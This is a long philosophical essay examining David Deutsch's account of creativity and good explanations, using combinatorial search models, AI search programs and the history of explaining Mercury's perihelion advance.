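
Deutsch calls anything that can create explanations a person, and he thinks that people can in principle understand whatever any other being can. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that the brain is a universal computer, able to run any program given enough time and memory, and that technology can supply more of both. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that aliens might understand things that humans never could, just as humans understand quantum mechanics and apes don't. Deutsch replies that any special part of an alien brain would only be doing computations, so an artificial device connected to a human brain could do the same job.

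This argument shows less than it seems to. Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. If so, apes already have adequate hardware and still explain nothing, so Deutsch needs a separate reason to think that the human "program" has no limits of its own. Instead, he challenges anyone who claims that some problem is beyond us to explain why, as mathematicians have done for propositions that nobody can prove or disprove. This is fair, but a limit could exist even if no one had explained it.

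Patel also asks whether the many American adults who can't find the expiry date on a driving licence could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch says that they could, unless they have brain damage, but that they might first have to want to and to learn a great deal of unfamiliar culture. As with Fodor's concepts, someone may be able to reach an idea in principle even if no one knows how they could do it.

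### Does "creativity" explain anything?

Deutsch says that we can't explain skyscrapers without creativity. He also says, in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, that no brain on Earth is close to knowing how brains achieve such things. If creativity is whatever produces new explanations, saying that Einstein found relativity by creativity is no more informative than the claim of a would-be doctor in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The statement about Einstein also fails Deutsch's own standard, that an explanation has to show how and why.

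Deutsch's best defence is that an idea can explain things at one level while the level below remains obscure. He tells Naval that chemists can explain many things in terms of acids that they couldn't explain in terms of the underlying physics. His account also rules out the direct transfer of ideas from teacher to pupil. If people create explanations only by conjecture and criticism, the pupil has to guess what the teacher means and correct the guess. In the Oxford Martin School essay, he adds that researchers who want to build a thinking machine need to know which ability they are trying to produce.

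This argument supports "conjecture and criticism" as an explanation better than it supports "creativity". Saying that creativity built Manhattan only rules out natural forces like wind and rain. We partly explain the buildings when we say that people guessed how to support a tall one and found out why some of their guesses were wrong. But this doesn't explain why a particular guess occurred to a particular person, which Campbell's theory also left unexplained.

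The Marginalian (2025) quotes Boden's view that creativity is a marvel but not a mystery, and that it rests on "everyday abilities", including perception, memory and self-criticism. Psychologists can study each of these abilities, which is an advantage over attributing creativity to a single unexplained one. But nearly everyone has them, and we can't tell from Boden's list how they combine to produce a new explanation.

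### A difference of kind or of degree?

Boden thinks we should ask how creative an idea is, rather than whether it is creative. But Deutsch thinks that a being either can create explanations or can't, and that evolution and animals can't. Popper gives this view little support, because he applied his cycle of problems and attempted solutions to living things as well as to theories. For example, a species may solve the problem of producing offspring so well that parents and young threaten to suffocate one another. It may then solve this new problem by evolving a way to scatter the young.

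Patel suggests that cats may have a limited form of creativity. A cat may open a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping onto the door handle, even if it has never seen another cat do this. This looks like a conjecture followed by a test. Deutsch replies that the cat's genes contain a sophisticated program for moving around in unfamiliar places, just as a wolf's genes enable it to run between trees it has never seen. He contrasts this with a dog stuck in a bush, which shakes itself but has no notion of making things temporarily worse to get out.

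But Deutsch could say the same about almost anything clever an animal did. Popper complained that the psychologist Alfred Adler could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one. To avoid the same complaint, Deutsch has to say in advance what animal behavior would prove him wrong. He does say that animals can't tell stories, but an animal without language might still be able to guess how a door works.

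His contrast between thought and natural selection is stronger, though he overstates it slightly. Not every step in evolution has to be an improvement, because mutations that don't affect survival can spread by chance. A structure can also change its function, as Stein and Lipton's half-wing did. Thinkers need intermediate steps too, since nobody who had only banged rocks together could have designed a skyscraper.

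The best reply to these points is another example Deutsch gives Naval, a system for deflecting asteroids. Large asteroids hit the Earth so rarely that no animal would gain anything from having part of such a system. Natural selection therefore wouldn't produce one, however long it continued. People who understand orbits can design one without waiting for an impact, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid. The two processes differ in what they can produce as well as in how fast they work, so it is reasonable to call this a difference of kind. But the example doesn't settle whether some animals can explain things a little.

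Prehistory raises a similar doubt about humans. Deutsch holds that our ancestors could create explanations for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost no progress. He thinks they used the ability mainly to learn their elders' ways, and that their cultures suppressed anything new. A defender of recombination can explain the slow progress more simply by saying that they had few ideas to combine. Ten ideas form only 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500. Yet a large stock of ideas doesn't explain why ancient Athens made so much more progress than the rest of the world at the time. Deutsch attributes such bursts of progress to a tradition of criticism, in which people may openly say what is wrong with inherited ideas.

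## How rare good explanations are among combinations and small changes

A growing stock of ideas gives people more to combine, but it also gives them more combinations to sort through, and nearly all of these are worthless. This is the basis of an argument against the view that people find explanations just by combining or altering old ideas:

1. The number of ideas that anyone could form by combining or altering existing ones is enormous.
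2. Good explanations make up a minute fraction of them.
3. Someone who combines or alters ideas without any direction is picking from them almost at random.
4. Someone who picks at random from so many candidates will almost never find a good explanation in the time available.
5. People do find good explanations, and some people find several.
6. Therefore, the people who find them are not combining or altering ideas without direction.

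Nobody has counted the good explanations, so the claim that they are rare needs a separate reason. The best reason is that an explanation has several parts, which have to agree with the facts and with one another. Suppose an explanation of a damp patch on a ceiling has to answer five questions: where the water comes from, how it gets above the ceiling, why the patch appears on cold mornings, why rain makes no difference and why the patch dries by noon. With ten possible answers to each question, there are 100,000 combinations. In most of them the answers don't fit together. For example, a leaking roof doesn't fit with rain making no difference. Each further question with ten possible answers multiplies the number of combinations by ten, and most of the new ones are bad.

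### From pairs to sets of ten

Suppose that a thinker has 1,000 ideas and considers one combination a minute without ever stopping.

| Ideas combined at once | Number of combinations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 347 days |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 316 years |
| 10 | about 2.6 × 10^23 | about 5 × 10^17 years |

A computer checking a billion sets of ten per second would still need about eight million years to go through them all. If anything, the counts are too low, because they cover only which ideas a thinker combines, not how she relates them. For example, she could combine Malthus and animal breeding into Darwin's theory, or into the false theory that overcrowded sheep select their breeders.

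A patient person could still go through all the pairs in a few years of ordinary working days, so the argument has little force against an explanation that joins two familiar facts, like the owner's idea about the cold pipe.

Even a search for a set of ten ideas becomes manageable if a thinker can tell when she has some of the right ones. Suppose any two of the ten right ideas explain a little, and each further one explains a little more. She can test pairs until she finds one that explains a little, then try adding each of the other 998 ideas, then each of the remaining 997, and so on until she has all ten. She needs at most 507,456 tests instead of 2.6 × 10^23.

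In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon report experiments that show how much such stepping stones matter. Their program, the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs in elementary logic. They gave it 52 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* in the book's order and let it use the theorems it had already proved. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each. The main exhaustive search method they had devised would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in minutes.

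They then cleared the proved theorems from the program's memory and gave it a later theorem that it had previously proved in about ten seconds. It failed, but when they restored one earlier theorem, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. The experiments support the argument about undirected search, but they also show that a search can succeed if it passes through useful intermediate results. Here Whitehead and Russell had already put those results in a helpful order, whereas a scientist with a new problem has no such order to follow.

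### When testing becomes the limit

In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) applied similar arithmetic to whole economies. In his model, inventors combine existing ideas, and each successful combination becomes an idea that they can combine with others. His example is Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials before he found one that worked as a light bulb filament.

The article *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model with 100 starting ideas and the assumption that 1 per cent of pairs are viable. Inventors test every new pair in each round. Rounding down, the numbers are:

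| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Viable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

If each test cost a million dollars, the United States' output in 2020, about $21 trillion, would have paid for 21 million tests. That would easily cover the sixth round, but the seventh would take more than seven years of output. From then on, more ideas to combine make no difference, because people already have more combinations than they can test. Weitzman concludes that growth depends in the end less on generating ideas than on the ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

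The long, slow start in this model fits the view that early humans made little progress because they had few ideas to combine. According to the article, Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman got the same pattern from a model of random tinkering, and argued that an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere eventually. But their model assumes that people notice and keep useful combinations, and Deutsch says most societies discouraged this.

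Assuming that one pair in a hundred is viable is also generous. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, the quality of combinations follows a bell curve, so improvements become scarcer as technology gets better. It takes about two tries to improve on a technology of average quality, about six at one standard deviation above the average, and more than three million at five. Growth can still be steady because the number of combinations rises fast enough to compensate, but only if people can sort through them at no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. The article compares this free sorting to Poincaré's report that useless combinations mostly never came to his mind. Jones's model therefore assumes the ability to recognize promising combinations, which is what most needs explaining.

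### Small changes and local peaks

Changing an idea one detail at a time avoids this explosion in the number of combinations. A design with 20 yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 versions, but only 20 of them differ from the current one in a single feature, which is few enough to test. However, a series of small improvements can lead to a version that no single change improves, even though better versions exist.

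*Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) analyses improvement by small changes as a walk on a landscape, a picture biologists often use. Each version is a point, its height is how good it is, and its neighbours are the versions that differ from it in one feature. Someone who only steps uphill will stop at a local optimum, a point higher than all its neighbours, even if there are much higher points elsewhere.

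Kauffman and Levin first supposed that the heights are random. A version with N features has N neighbours, and any one of these N + 1 points is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that a given version is a local optimum is therefore 1/(N + 1), and since there are 2^N versions, the expected number of local optima is

2^N / (N + 1)

For N = 20, this is 1,048,576 / 21, or nearly 50,000, and only one of them is the best version overall. Even someone who starts from the worst version can expect to get stuck after about four steps.

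Considering more changes at a time helps by reducing the number of local optima, but the number of alternatives to test rises quickly. Someone who considers changing one or two features at a time has 210 alternatives to test at each step, and the number of local optima falls to about 4,970. With up to five changes at a time, there are about 48 local optima and 21,699 alternatives to test at each step.

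A searcher could also make a long jump by changing many features at once. Kauffman and Levin calculated that the expected wait for the next improvement doubles after each one, because an average improvement halves the share of versions that are better still. Ten improvements take about a thousand tries, and twenty take about a million. They found roughly this pattern when they used a computer to search for the shortest route through 100 cities by rearranging the route at random. A long jump also loses whatever was good about the present version.

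Random heights make the problem look worse than it usually is. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017) give the same 1/(N + 1) chance in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, but point out that studies of real organisms have found smoother landscapes. At the opposite extreme, each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the others, so there is only one peak, which small steps always reach. A landscape can have several peaks only if some change helps one version and harms another.

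Explanations often seem to be like this. To get from her condensation theory to the plumber's cracked pipe, the owner has to change both where the water comes from and how it gets out. If she changes only the source, water inside a sealed pipe would have to condense on the outside, which makes no sense. But nobody has measured a landscape of explanations, and its shape would depend on which details we counted as features. The model shows how small improvements can fail, but it doesn't measure how often they do in science.

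### Five changes at once

Computer scientists study such gaps with a puzzle called a jump function. In a version with 20 switches, the score rises with each switch that is on, up to 15. With 16 to 19 on, the score is lower, and with all 20 on, it is the highest possible. To get from 15 to the highest score, a program must turn on the remaining five switches together, because turning on only some of them lowers the score.

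Suppose that on each try the program flips every switch with a probability of one in 20. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) gives the chance of crossing a gap of k changes among n switches as

(1 − 1/n)^(n − k) × (1/n)^k

The first factor is the chance of leaving the correct switches alone, and the second is the chance of flipping all the wrong ones. For n = 20 and k = 5, the chance of doing both is about one in 6.9 million. If only one switch were wrong, it would be about one in 53. Since 6.9 million tries is more than six times the number of possible settings, the program would do better to try every setting in order. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) notes that if a search gets no useful feedback until it hits the target, no method can beat exhaustive search.

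Recombination does surprisingly well on this puzzle. Suppose two programs are both stuck with 15 switches on, but a different five are off in each. A new program that copies each switch at random from one parent or the other will have the ten switches that are on in both parents. For each of the other ten, it has to copy the parent whose switch is on, and the chance of doing this every time is 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Runtime of the cGA on Jump Functions* (2019) reports that recombination can greatly reduce search time in general if something keeps the population diverse. Combining two ideas that are wrong in different places can therefore achieve more than millions of small changes to either one. The odds are this good only because each correct setting is already in one parent or the other.

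A search can also cross a gap by learning what kinds of changes tend to work. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, put up to five bugs into a short program that checks whether the sum of four digits, each 0 or 1, is odd or even. Four of the bugs were wrong variable names, and the fifth was a wrong number in the final calculation. In 100,000 tries, random mutation never fixed all five in a single step. A language model trained on changes that human programmers had made to code fixed all five at once. Adding more wrong variable names hardly affected its success rate, but adding the fifth bug, a different kind, lowered it.

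The model's advantage came from the programmers' changes it had learned from, but it extended to problems those programmers had not worked on. Lehman and colleagues also used the model to alter programs that design simple walking robots, a task it had not been trained on. Starting from one mediocre design, the model and a separate procedure for selecting its results produced hundreds of thousands of working designs.

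### Could a program list every hypothesis?

Some people who think about AI reply that creativity is just search, and that experience only makes the search faster. A program could list every hypothesis, work out what each one predicts and discard those that conflict with the data. It would eventually reach every explanation that a program can express, without insight or understanding of the problem. If so, the rarity of good explanations affects only how long the search takes.

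Solomonoff developed the most complete version of this idea in the 1960s. Each hypothesis is a computer program that produces a series of observations. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves its weight and simpler hypotheses count for more. To predict the next observation, one discards every program that conflicts with the observations so far and adds up the weights of the rest. The full calculation is impossible, partly because some programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which. A practical version must limit the programs' length and running time.

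Testing every possible string takes too long even for very short texts. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, strings of 100 bits, which is only enough to store about a dozen characters of ordinary text. A computer that tested a billion strings every second would need about 4 × 10^13 years to test them all, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could test all the strings of only about 110 bits.

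The best reply is that a hypothesis can be very short in the right language. Someone with a vocabulary of about a thousand useful concepts needs ten bits to pick one, so a hypothesis made of five concepts takes 50 bits. A computer running a billion tests a second could test every such hypothesis in 13 days. But most of the work is then in acquiring the vocabulary, as Rule and Piantadosi's comparison with programming languages would suggest. That speed is also possible only if the data are already in the computer, and testing an explanation of a disease may take years. When good candidates are this rare, even a slightly unreliable test will pass far more bad ones than good ones.

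Speed matters when one process takes an afternoon and another would take many times the age of the universe. "Creativity is search" may still be true, but only in a sense so broad that it doesn't distinguish Darwin from a program that lists strings. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog raises a similar triviality objection, arguing that saying AlphaZero only recombined existing moves when it came up with new openings in Go is as unhelpful as describing human creativity as recombining ways to contract one's muscles.

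### What guides the search

The rarity argument rules out undirected search, but successful ideas could still be combinations. A set of ten ideas that explains something is one of the 2.6 × 10^23 sets, however rare such sets are. Few theorists defend undirected search. Poincaré thought that his mind filtered combinations before he was aware of them, and Campbell proposed vicarious selectors. The argument mainly counts against the slogan that creativity is *just* connecting things. Defenders of recombination can reject the third premise, but then they have to say what directs the thinker. So does Deutsch, because calling an idea a conjecture doesn't explain why it is so much better than a random one.

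A well-guided search can be short. If each question rules out half of the remaining candidates, 78 questions are enough to narrow 2.6 × 10^23 sets to one. However, questions that rule out so many candidates are hard to find.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a paper on AI agents that improve their own code, gives a simple model of how failures can supply such questions. An agent has many settings, and it can do a task only if every setting the task depends on is right. Suppose that one failed task depends on settings 1 to 10 and another on settings 8 to 17. After the first failure alone, any of ten settings could be the cause. If the same fault caused both failures, it must be in setting 8, 9 or 10. The comparison works only if the failures share a cause, and somebody has to guess that they do.

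A thinker can also rely on learned shortcuts. A roofer who has seen hundreds of damp ceilings may look first for a slipped tile, and he will usually be right without thinking about how water moves. Programs can use shortcuts too. Liu's *“What” and “Where” is design creativity* describes how BACON, a program by Simon and his colleagues, arrived at several scientific laws when it had the right heuristics and data. One was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to orbit (P). BACON's basic rules were to divide one quantity by another if they rise together, and to multiply them if one rises as the other falls. D and P rise together, so BACON tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two to get D^2/P. D^2/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those to get D^3/P^2, which is the same for every planet.

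Three steps were enough to find the result without searching through countless formulas, but the researchers had supplied the rules and chosen distance and time as the quantities to compare. The result also wasn't an explanation; that came only with Newton's theory of gravity.

Someone who understands why something happens can skip many possibilities without trying each one. When the owner ruled out a leaking roof, she also ruled out slipped tiles, cracked flashing and every other fault that lets in rain, including faults she had never heard of. The roofer would climb the ladder anyway, out of habit. If he also understands why roofs leak, he can see that this ceiling is an exception before climbing. Likewise, an engineer who understands flight can propose a one-piece tailplane without building the useless versions in between.

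The contrast is only partial, because Campbell would trace the owner's understanding to earlier trials too, and learned shortcuts can carry over to new tasks, as they did with the walking robots. But past success alone doesn't show whether a shortcut will still work when conditions change, and someone who knows why it worked can often tell. This gives Deutsch a good reason to think that explanations help people find further explanations, though it doesn't explain how anyone found the first ones.

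## What separates a new explanation from a variant of an old one

People who understand something can use that understanding to look for a better explanation, but they may find only a variant of the old one. Rarity doesn't help to tell the two apart, because good explanations are rare whether or not they are new. Boden's test doesn't help much either, since the plumber's explanation that a pipe had cracked was new but broke no rule.

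Deutsch's criterion is more useful here. He calls an explanation hard to vary if nobody can change its details without spoiling its account of the facts. This criterion identifies good explanations rather than new ones, but the two are connected. When a surprising fact contradicts an explanation that is easy to vary, people can adjust a detail and carry on with a variant, but if the explanation is hard to vary, they have to look for a new one.

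### Persephone and the tilted Earth

In the TED talk *A new way to explain explanation*, Deutsch (2009) compares two accounts of the seasons. In the Greek myth, Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, goddess of spring, and releases her under a marriage contract that makes her return to him every year. Each time she returns, her mother Demeter, goddess of the earth, grieves and makes the world cold and barren. In a version Deutsch makes up, Persephone escapes and comes back each spring to take revenge by cooling the underworld. The heat she drives out rises to the surface and makes summer. This version accounts for the same seasons but asserts nearly the opposite about what the gods do. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) points out that any other deity could take Demeter's place.

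The Greek myth that Demeter's grief causes winter is testable. It implies that winter comes everywhere at once, but Australia has summer during the Greek winter. Deutsch notes that Greeks who learned this could easily have said that Demeter banishes the heat around her to the other hemisphere. This new version would have passed the test without helping them understand the seasons any better.

According to the modern explanation of the seasons, the Earth's axis points in the same direction all year, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year and away for the other half. A surface that leans away from a source of heat receives less of it. People can check this, and that a spinning ball's axis keeps its direction, without thinking about seasons. Together, these facts imply that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons and that the Sun climbs higher in summer. If both hemispheres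 had winter in January, no small change could have rescued the theory.

Earth's tilt is about 23 degrees. A tilt of 15 degrees would also produce seasons, but we can't adjust the angle to suit the explanation because other facts determine it. Outside the tropics, the height of the midday Sun changes by twice the tilt between midwinter and midsummer, so anyone can measure the tilt using the shadow of a stick. By contrast, nothing outside the myth determines the terms of Persephone's marriage.

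Many people believe that summer comes when the Earth is nearer to the Sun. This explanation involves the same Sun, Earth and orbit as the one based on the tilt of the Earth's axis, but it gives a different reason for the warmth, so it is a rival and not a variant. It is false, because Australia has summer while the Northern Hemisphere has winter.

The tilt also explains why the Sun doesn't set at midsummer in the far north, and why Mars, which leans by a similar angle, has seasons. Deutsch calls this power to solve problems beyond the original one "reach". *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (Elton, 2020) describes Deutsch's view that theories have reach because they are hard to vary. The tilt theory suggests why, since its details are tied to general facts about heat and spinning bodies and it applies wherever those facts hold, whereas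 the story of Demeter's grief has no implications for Mars.

### Forty-three arcseconds

The seasons are an easy case, since nobody now defends the myth. The planet Mercury is a harder one because serious astronomers proposed all the rival explanations, most of which accounted for the original puzzle.

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and its closest point to the Sun is called the perihelion. Under Newton's theory, the perihelion would stay in the same place if the Sun and Mercury were alone. In fact, it moves slowly forward. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, give the following figures from 1947. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.

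| Cause | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which shifts the observer's frame | 5,025.6 |
| Pull of Venus | 277.9 |
| Pull of Jupiter | 153.6 |
| Pull of the Earth | 90.0 |
| Other planets and the Sun's shape | 10.0 |
| Total explained | 5,557.2 |
| Observed | 5,599.7 |
| Unexplained | 42.6 (± 0.9) |

The unexplained part would take about three million years to carry the perihelion around the Sun once. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found it in 1859. Ni (2005) reports in *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* that Le Verrier used 397 observations from Paris and 14 of Mercury crossing the Sun's face. He put the excess at 38 arcseconds per century, which the American astronomer Simon Newcomb corrected to 43 in 1882.

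### An extra planet

Le Verrier had already solved a similar problem with Uranus, which had been straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers had suggested that the ether was slowing it down, that it had a large unseen satellite, or that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun. Le Verrier combined Newton's law with the idea of an unknown planet and calculated where that planet had to be. In 1846 Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within one degree of that position.

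For Mercury, Le Verrier proposed the same combination, this time with a planet between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers named it Vulcan and searched for it for decades. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings.

The two proposals are alike in form, but the evidence constrained them very differently. Costa (2025) points out in *Evidence and Elimination* that Uranus's errors formed a pattern over many observations, while Mercury's excess was a single number. Le Verrier used the pattern to work out where to look. According to *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), the 43 arcseconds only limited which combinations of mass and distance Vulcan could have. Roughly, a Vulcan half as far from the Sun would have the same effect on Mercury if it were four times as massive.

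Astronomers could also replace the planet with something else. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, list a ring of matter around the Sun and a slight flattening of the Sun itself, each with a quantity its supporters could adjust to fit. Charles Lane Poor still defended the ring in a 1921 paper against relativity. More recently, Pogossian (2022), in *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion*, tunes Vulcan's orbit to give exactly the right excess. *And if Vulcan was a primordial black hole of planetary-mass ?* (2025) replaces the planet with a small black hole, which would explain why nobody has seen it. The black hole's calculated effects on Venus, the Earth and Mars differ from those of general relativity by a factor of at least two, but the paper leaves the question to long-term observations.

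Whether an explanation is new depends on which question it answers. To explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier kept Newton's account of gravity and added another planet, Neptune, for it to act on. As an explanation of gravity, his proposal was a variant, though it led to a great discovery. As an explanation of Uranus's motion, it was new, because it attributed the straying to an unknown planet rather than to drag from the ether or an unseen satellite.

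### A slightly different exponent

In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with the square of distance. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that the exponent might not be exactly 2. Suppose it is 2 + δ, where δ is a very small number. Let r be the planet's distance from the Sun, u = 1/r, and φ the angle through which the planet has travelled. The orbit then satisfies

d²u/dφ² + u = K u^δ

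where K is a constant that depends on the Sun's mass and the planet's motion. On a circular orbit u keeps a fixed value u₀, so u₀ = K u₀^δ. Now suppose the planet strays slightly from the circle, so that u = u₀ + x. The small change x alters the right-hand side by δK u₀^(δ − 1) x, which is simply δx. This leaves

d²x/dφ² + (1 − δ)x = 0

so x swings back and forth, and the planet returns to perihelion each time φ increases by

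2π / √(1 − δ) ≈ 2π + πδ

The perihelion therefore advances by about πδ per revolution. Mercury's orbit is noticeably elongated, but this changes the result by only about 1 per cent.

Mercury goes round the Sun 415 times a century, so an excess of 43 arcseconds per century is about 0.1036 arcseconds, or 5.02 × 10^−7 radians, per revolution. Dividing by π gives δ = 1.6 × 10^−7 and an exponent of 2.00000016, the value Hall proposed. Hall could have matched any small excess by adjusting the exponent. An exponent of 2.00000014 would have fitted Le Verrier's 38 arcseconds equally well, and one slightly below 2 would have worked if the perihelion had moved backwards.

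Berche and Medina note that the exponent that made Hall's formula fit Mercury gave poor results for the other planets. This is because the formula gives every planet the same advance per revolution, however far it is from the Sun, so the advance over a century depends only on how many revolutions the planet makes. The column for Hall below is calculated from this rule, and the other figures are from Berche and Medina, in arcseconds per century. The measurements are more recent than Hall's proposal.

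| Planet | Revolutions per century | Hall's exponent | General relativity | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 415 | 43 | 43.0 | 43.1 ± 0.5 |
| Venus | 163 | 16.8 | 8.6 | 8.4 ± 4.8 |
| Earth | 100 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 5.0 ± 1.2 |

Venus's perihelion is hard to locate because its orbit is nearly circular, so that measurement is too uncertain to decide much, but Earth's is clear evidence against Hall's proposal. A defender could fit every measurement by giving each planet its own exponent, but the result would be more a list of the measurements than a law of gravity.

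### Curved spacetime

Hall and Le Verrier both assumed that the Sun pulls on planets across empty space. In general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, there is no such pull. Mass and energy curve spacetime, and a planet follows the straightest path available to it. The equation for the orbit becomes

d²u/dφ² + u = K + 3GMu²/c²

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass and c the speed of light. The same steps as before, for a planet that strays slightly from a circle, give

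d²x/dφ² + (1 − 6GM/(ac²(1 − e²)))x = 0

where a is the orbit's average radius (half its longest diameter) and e its eccentricity, a measure of how elongated it is. The fraction 6GM/(ac²(1 − e²)) takes the place of Hall's δ, so the advance per revolution is π times that fraction:

6πGM / (ac²(1 − e²))

For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres. For Mercury, a is 57.91 million kilometres and e is 0.2056, so a(1 − e²) is 55.46 million kilometres. The advance is then

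6π × 1.477 / 55,460,000 = 5.02 × 10^−7 radians

or 0.1035 arcseconds per revolution. Multiplying by 415 revolutions gives 43 arcseconds per century.

Astronomers and physicists had measured every quantity in the formula for other reasons, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. If Newcomb had confirmed 38 arcseconds, that would have been evidence against general relativity. The calculation also explains Hall's partial success. His 0.00000016 is the value of 6GM/(ac²(1 − e²)) for Mercury, and because a is larger for Venus and the Earth, no single exponent could fit all three planets.

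Einstein knew about the excess, which was more than fifty years old by 1915, so it is a weaker example of reach than the theory's other results. The theory implied that starlight passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds. British expeditions found reasonably good agreement during the eclipse of 1919, although Ni says that such observations were accurate to 10 to 20 per cent at best before 1960. The theory also implied that radar signals take slightly longer to return when they pass near the Sun. Unlike Hall's exponent, it had implications for clocks, which should run more slowly where gravity is stronger. Physicists argued about this until laboratory experiments settled the matter in the 1960s. *The Theory of Everything* similarly says that the theory matters more for revealing that spacetime is curved than for slightly better predictions about planets.

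Einstein already had the geometry of curved spaces, his own special theory of relativity, and Loránd Eötvös's precise experiments showing that different substances fall at the same rate, as a defender of recombination can point out. But the geometry described what curved spaces are like without implying that the Sun curves anything.

Others also tried to combine gravity with special relativity and got different theories. According to a survey quoted by Berche and Medina, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström's 1912 attempt gave a Mercury orbit that moved backwards, by a sixth of the observed amount. Special relativity alone gives a forward advance of only about 7 arcseconds. Nordström's theory also had no number he could tune to fit Mercury's orbit, so having nothing to adjust doesn't make a theory true. Deutsch's criterion also requires an explanation to account for the facts.

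### What to ask of a proposal

These cases suggest asking what exists according to a proposal, which of its parts people could change without losing its fit with the evidence, and which other problems it solves.

| Proposal | New claim about the world | What people could adjust | Other problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | A planet beyond Uranus pulls on it | Mass and orbit, within narrow limits | Led astronomers to a new planet |
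| Vulcan | A planet inside Mercury's orbit pulls on it | Mass and distance | None |
| Hall's exponent | Gravity weakens slightly faster with distance | The exponent | None, and other planets fitted worse |
| General relativity | Mass and energy curve spacetime | Nothing, given the Sun's mass and Mercury's orbit | Bending of light, slowing of clocks, delay of radar signals |

The question about what exists bears most directly on whether an explanation is new. Vulcan and Hall's exponent both keep Newton's pull across space, so they are variants of his explanation of gravity, while general relativity replaces the pull with curved spacetime. The other two questions are more about whether an explanation is good. A proposal can claim that something entirely new exists and still be as easy to vary as the Persephone myth.

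The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward have a measure of explanatory depth that overlaps with reach. *Explanations from contemporary quantum theories* (2011) describes their view that an explanation is deeper if it answers a wider range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Hall's law answers some of these questions, but it wrongly implies that Mercury's advance per revolution would stay the same if the planet were twice as far from the Sun. General relativity answers that question correctly and also predicts what would happen to a beam of light or a clock in the same place.

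The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought we should judge a series of theories instead of one at a time. He called such a series a research programme. It has a hard core of central claims and a protective belt of other assumptions, which its supporters can change when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions that turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only shield the core from awkward facts. Proposing the planet Neptune was progressive because astronomers then found it. Proposing the planet Vulcan looked equally promising at the time, and it became a failure only when nobody could find it.

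Lakatos's standard is therefore easier to apply in hindsight. Deutsch's can be applied earlier, because an astronomer in 1860 could already see that one number from Mercury's orbit could not determine both Vulcan's mass and its distance from the Sun. Lakatos's standard also fits Hall's proposal awkwardly, because the inverse-square law belongs to the core of Newton's programme. Hall abandoned that core by changing the law, even though he altered the exponent by less than one part in ten million and kept Newton's picture of what gravity is. Deutsch's criterion seems to classify his proposal better.

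The historian Thomas Kuhn distinguished normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles within a shared framework, from revolutions that replace the framework. The search for Vulcan was normal science, while general relativity was part of a revolution. Kuhn argued that words change their meaning in a revolution. For example, mass can turn into energy in Einstein's physics but not in Newton's. If he is right, a list of the ideas in a new theory may look familiar only because scientists have kept the old words.

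Kuhn also thought that scientists choose between theories by five criteria, which *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He didn't think they formed a rule, because two reasonable scientists can weigh them differently. Scope and fruitfulness together roughly correspond to an explanation's reach, but none of the criteria corresponds exactly to being hard to vary. Hall's law met three of them, since it was consistent, simple and, for Mercury, accurate.

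### Can anyone measure it?

Critics of Deutsch's criterion can object that there is no agreed way to measure how hard an explanation is to vary. In *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, the physicist Sean Carroll asked how formal the idea of a good explanation could be made. Deutsch answered that nobody can formalise it, because people can always invent new kinds of explanation. He compared this to mathematics, where no fixed system of proof can prove every truth. He denied that this makes the criterion a matter of taste, since people can still argue about whether an explanation is bad, and one that could account for anything is clearly bad.

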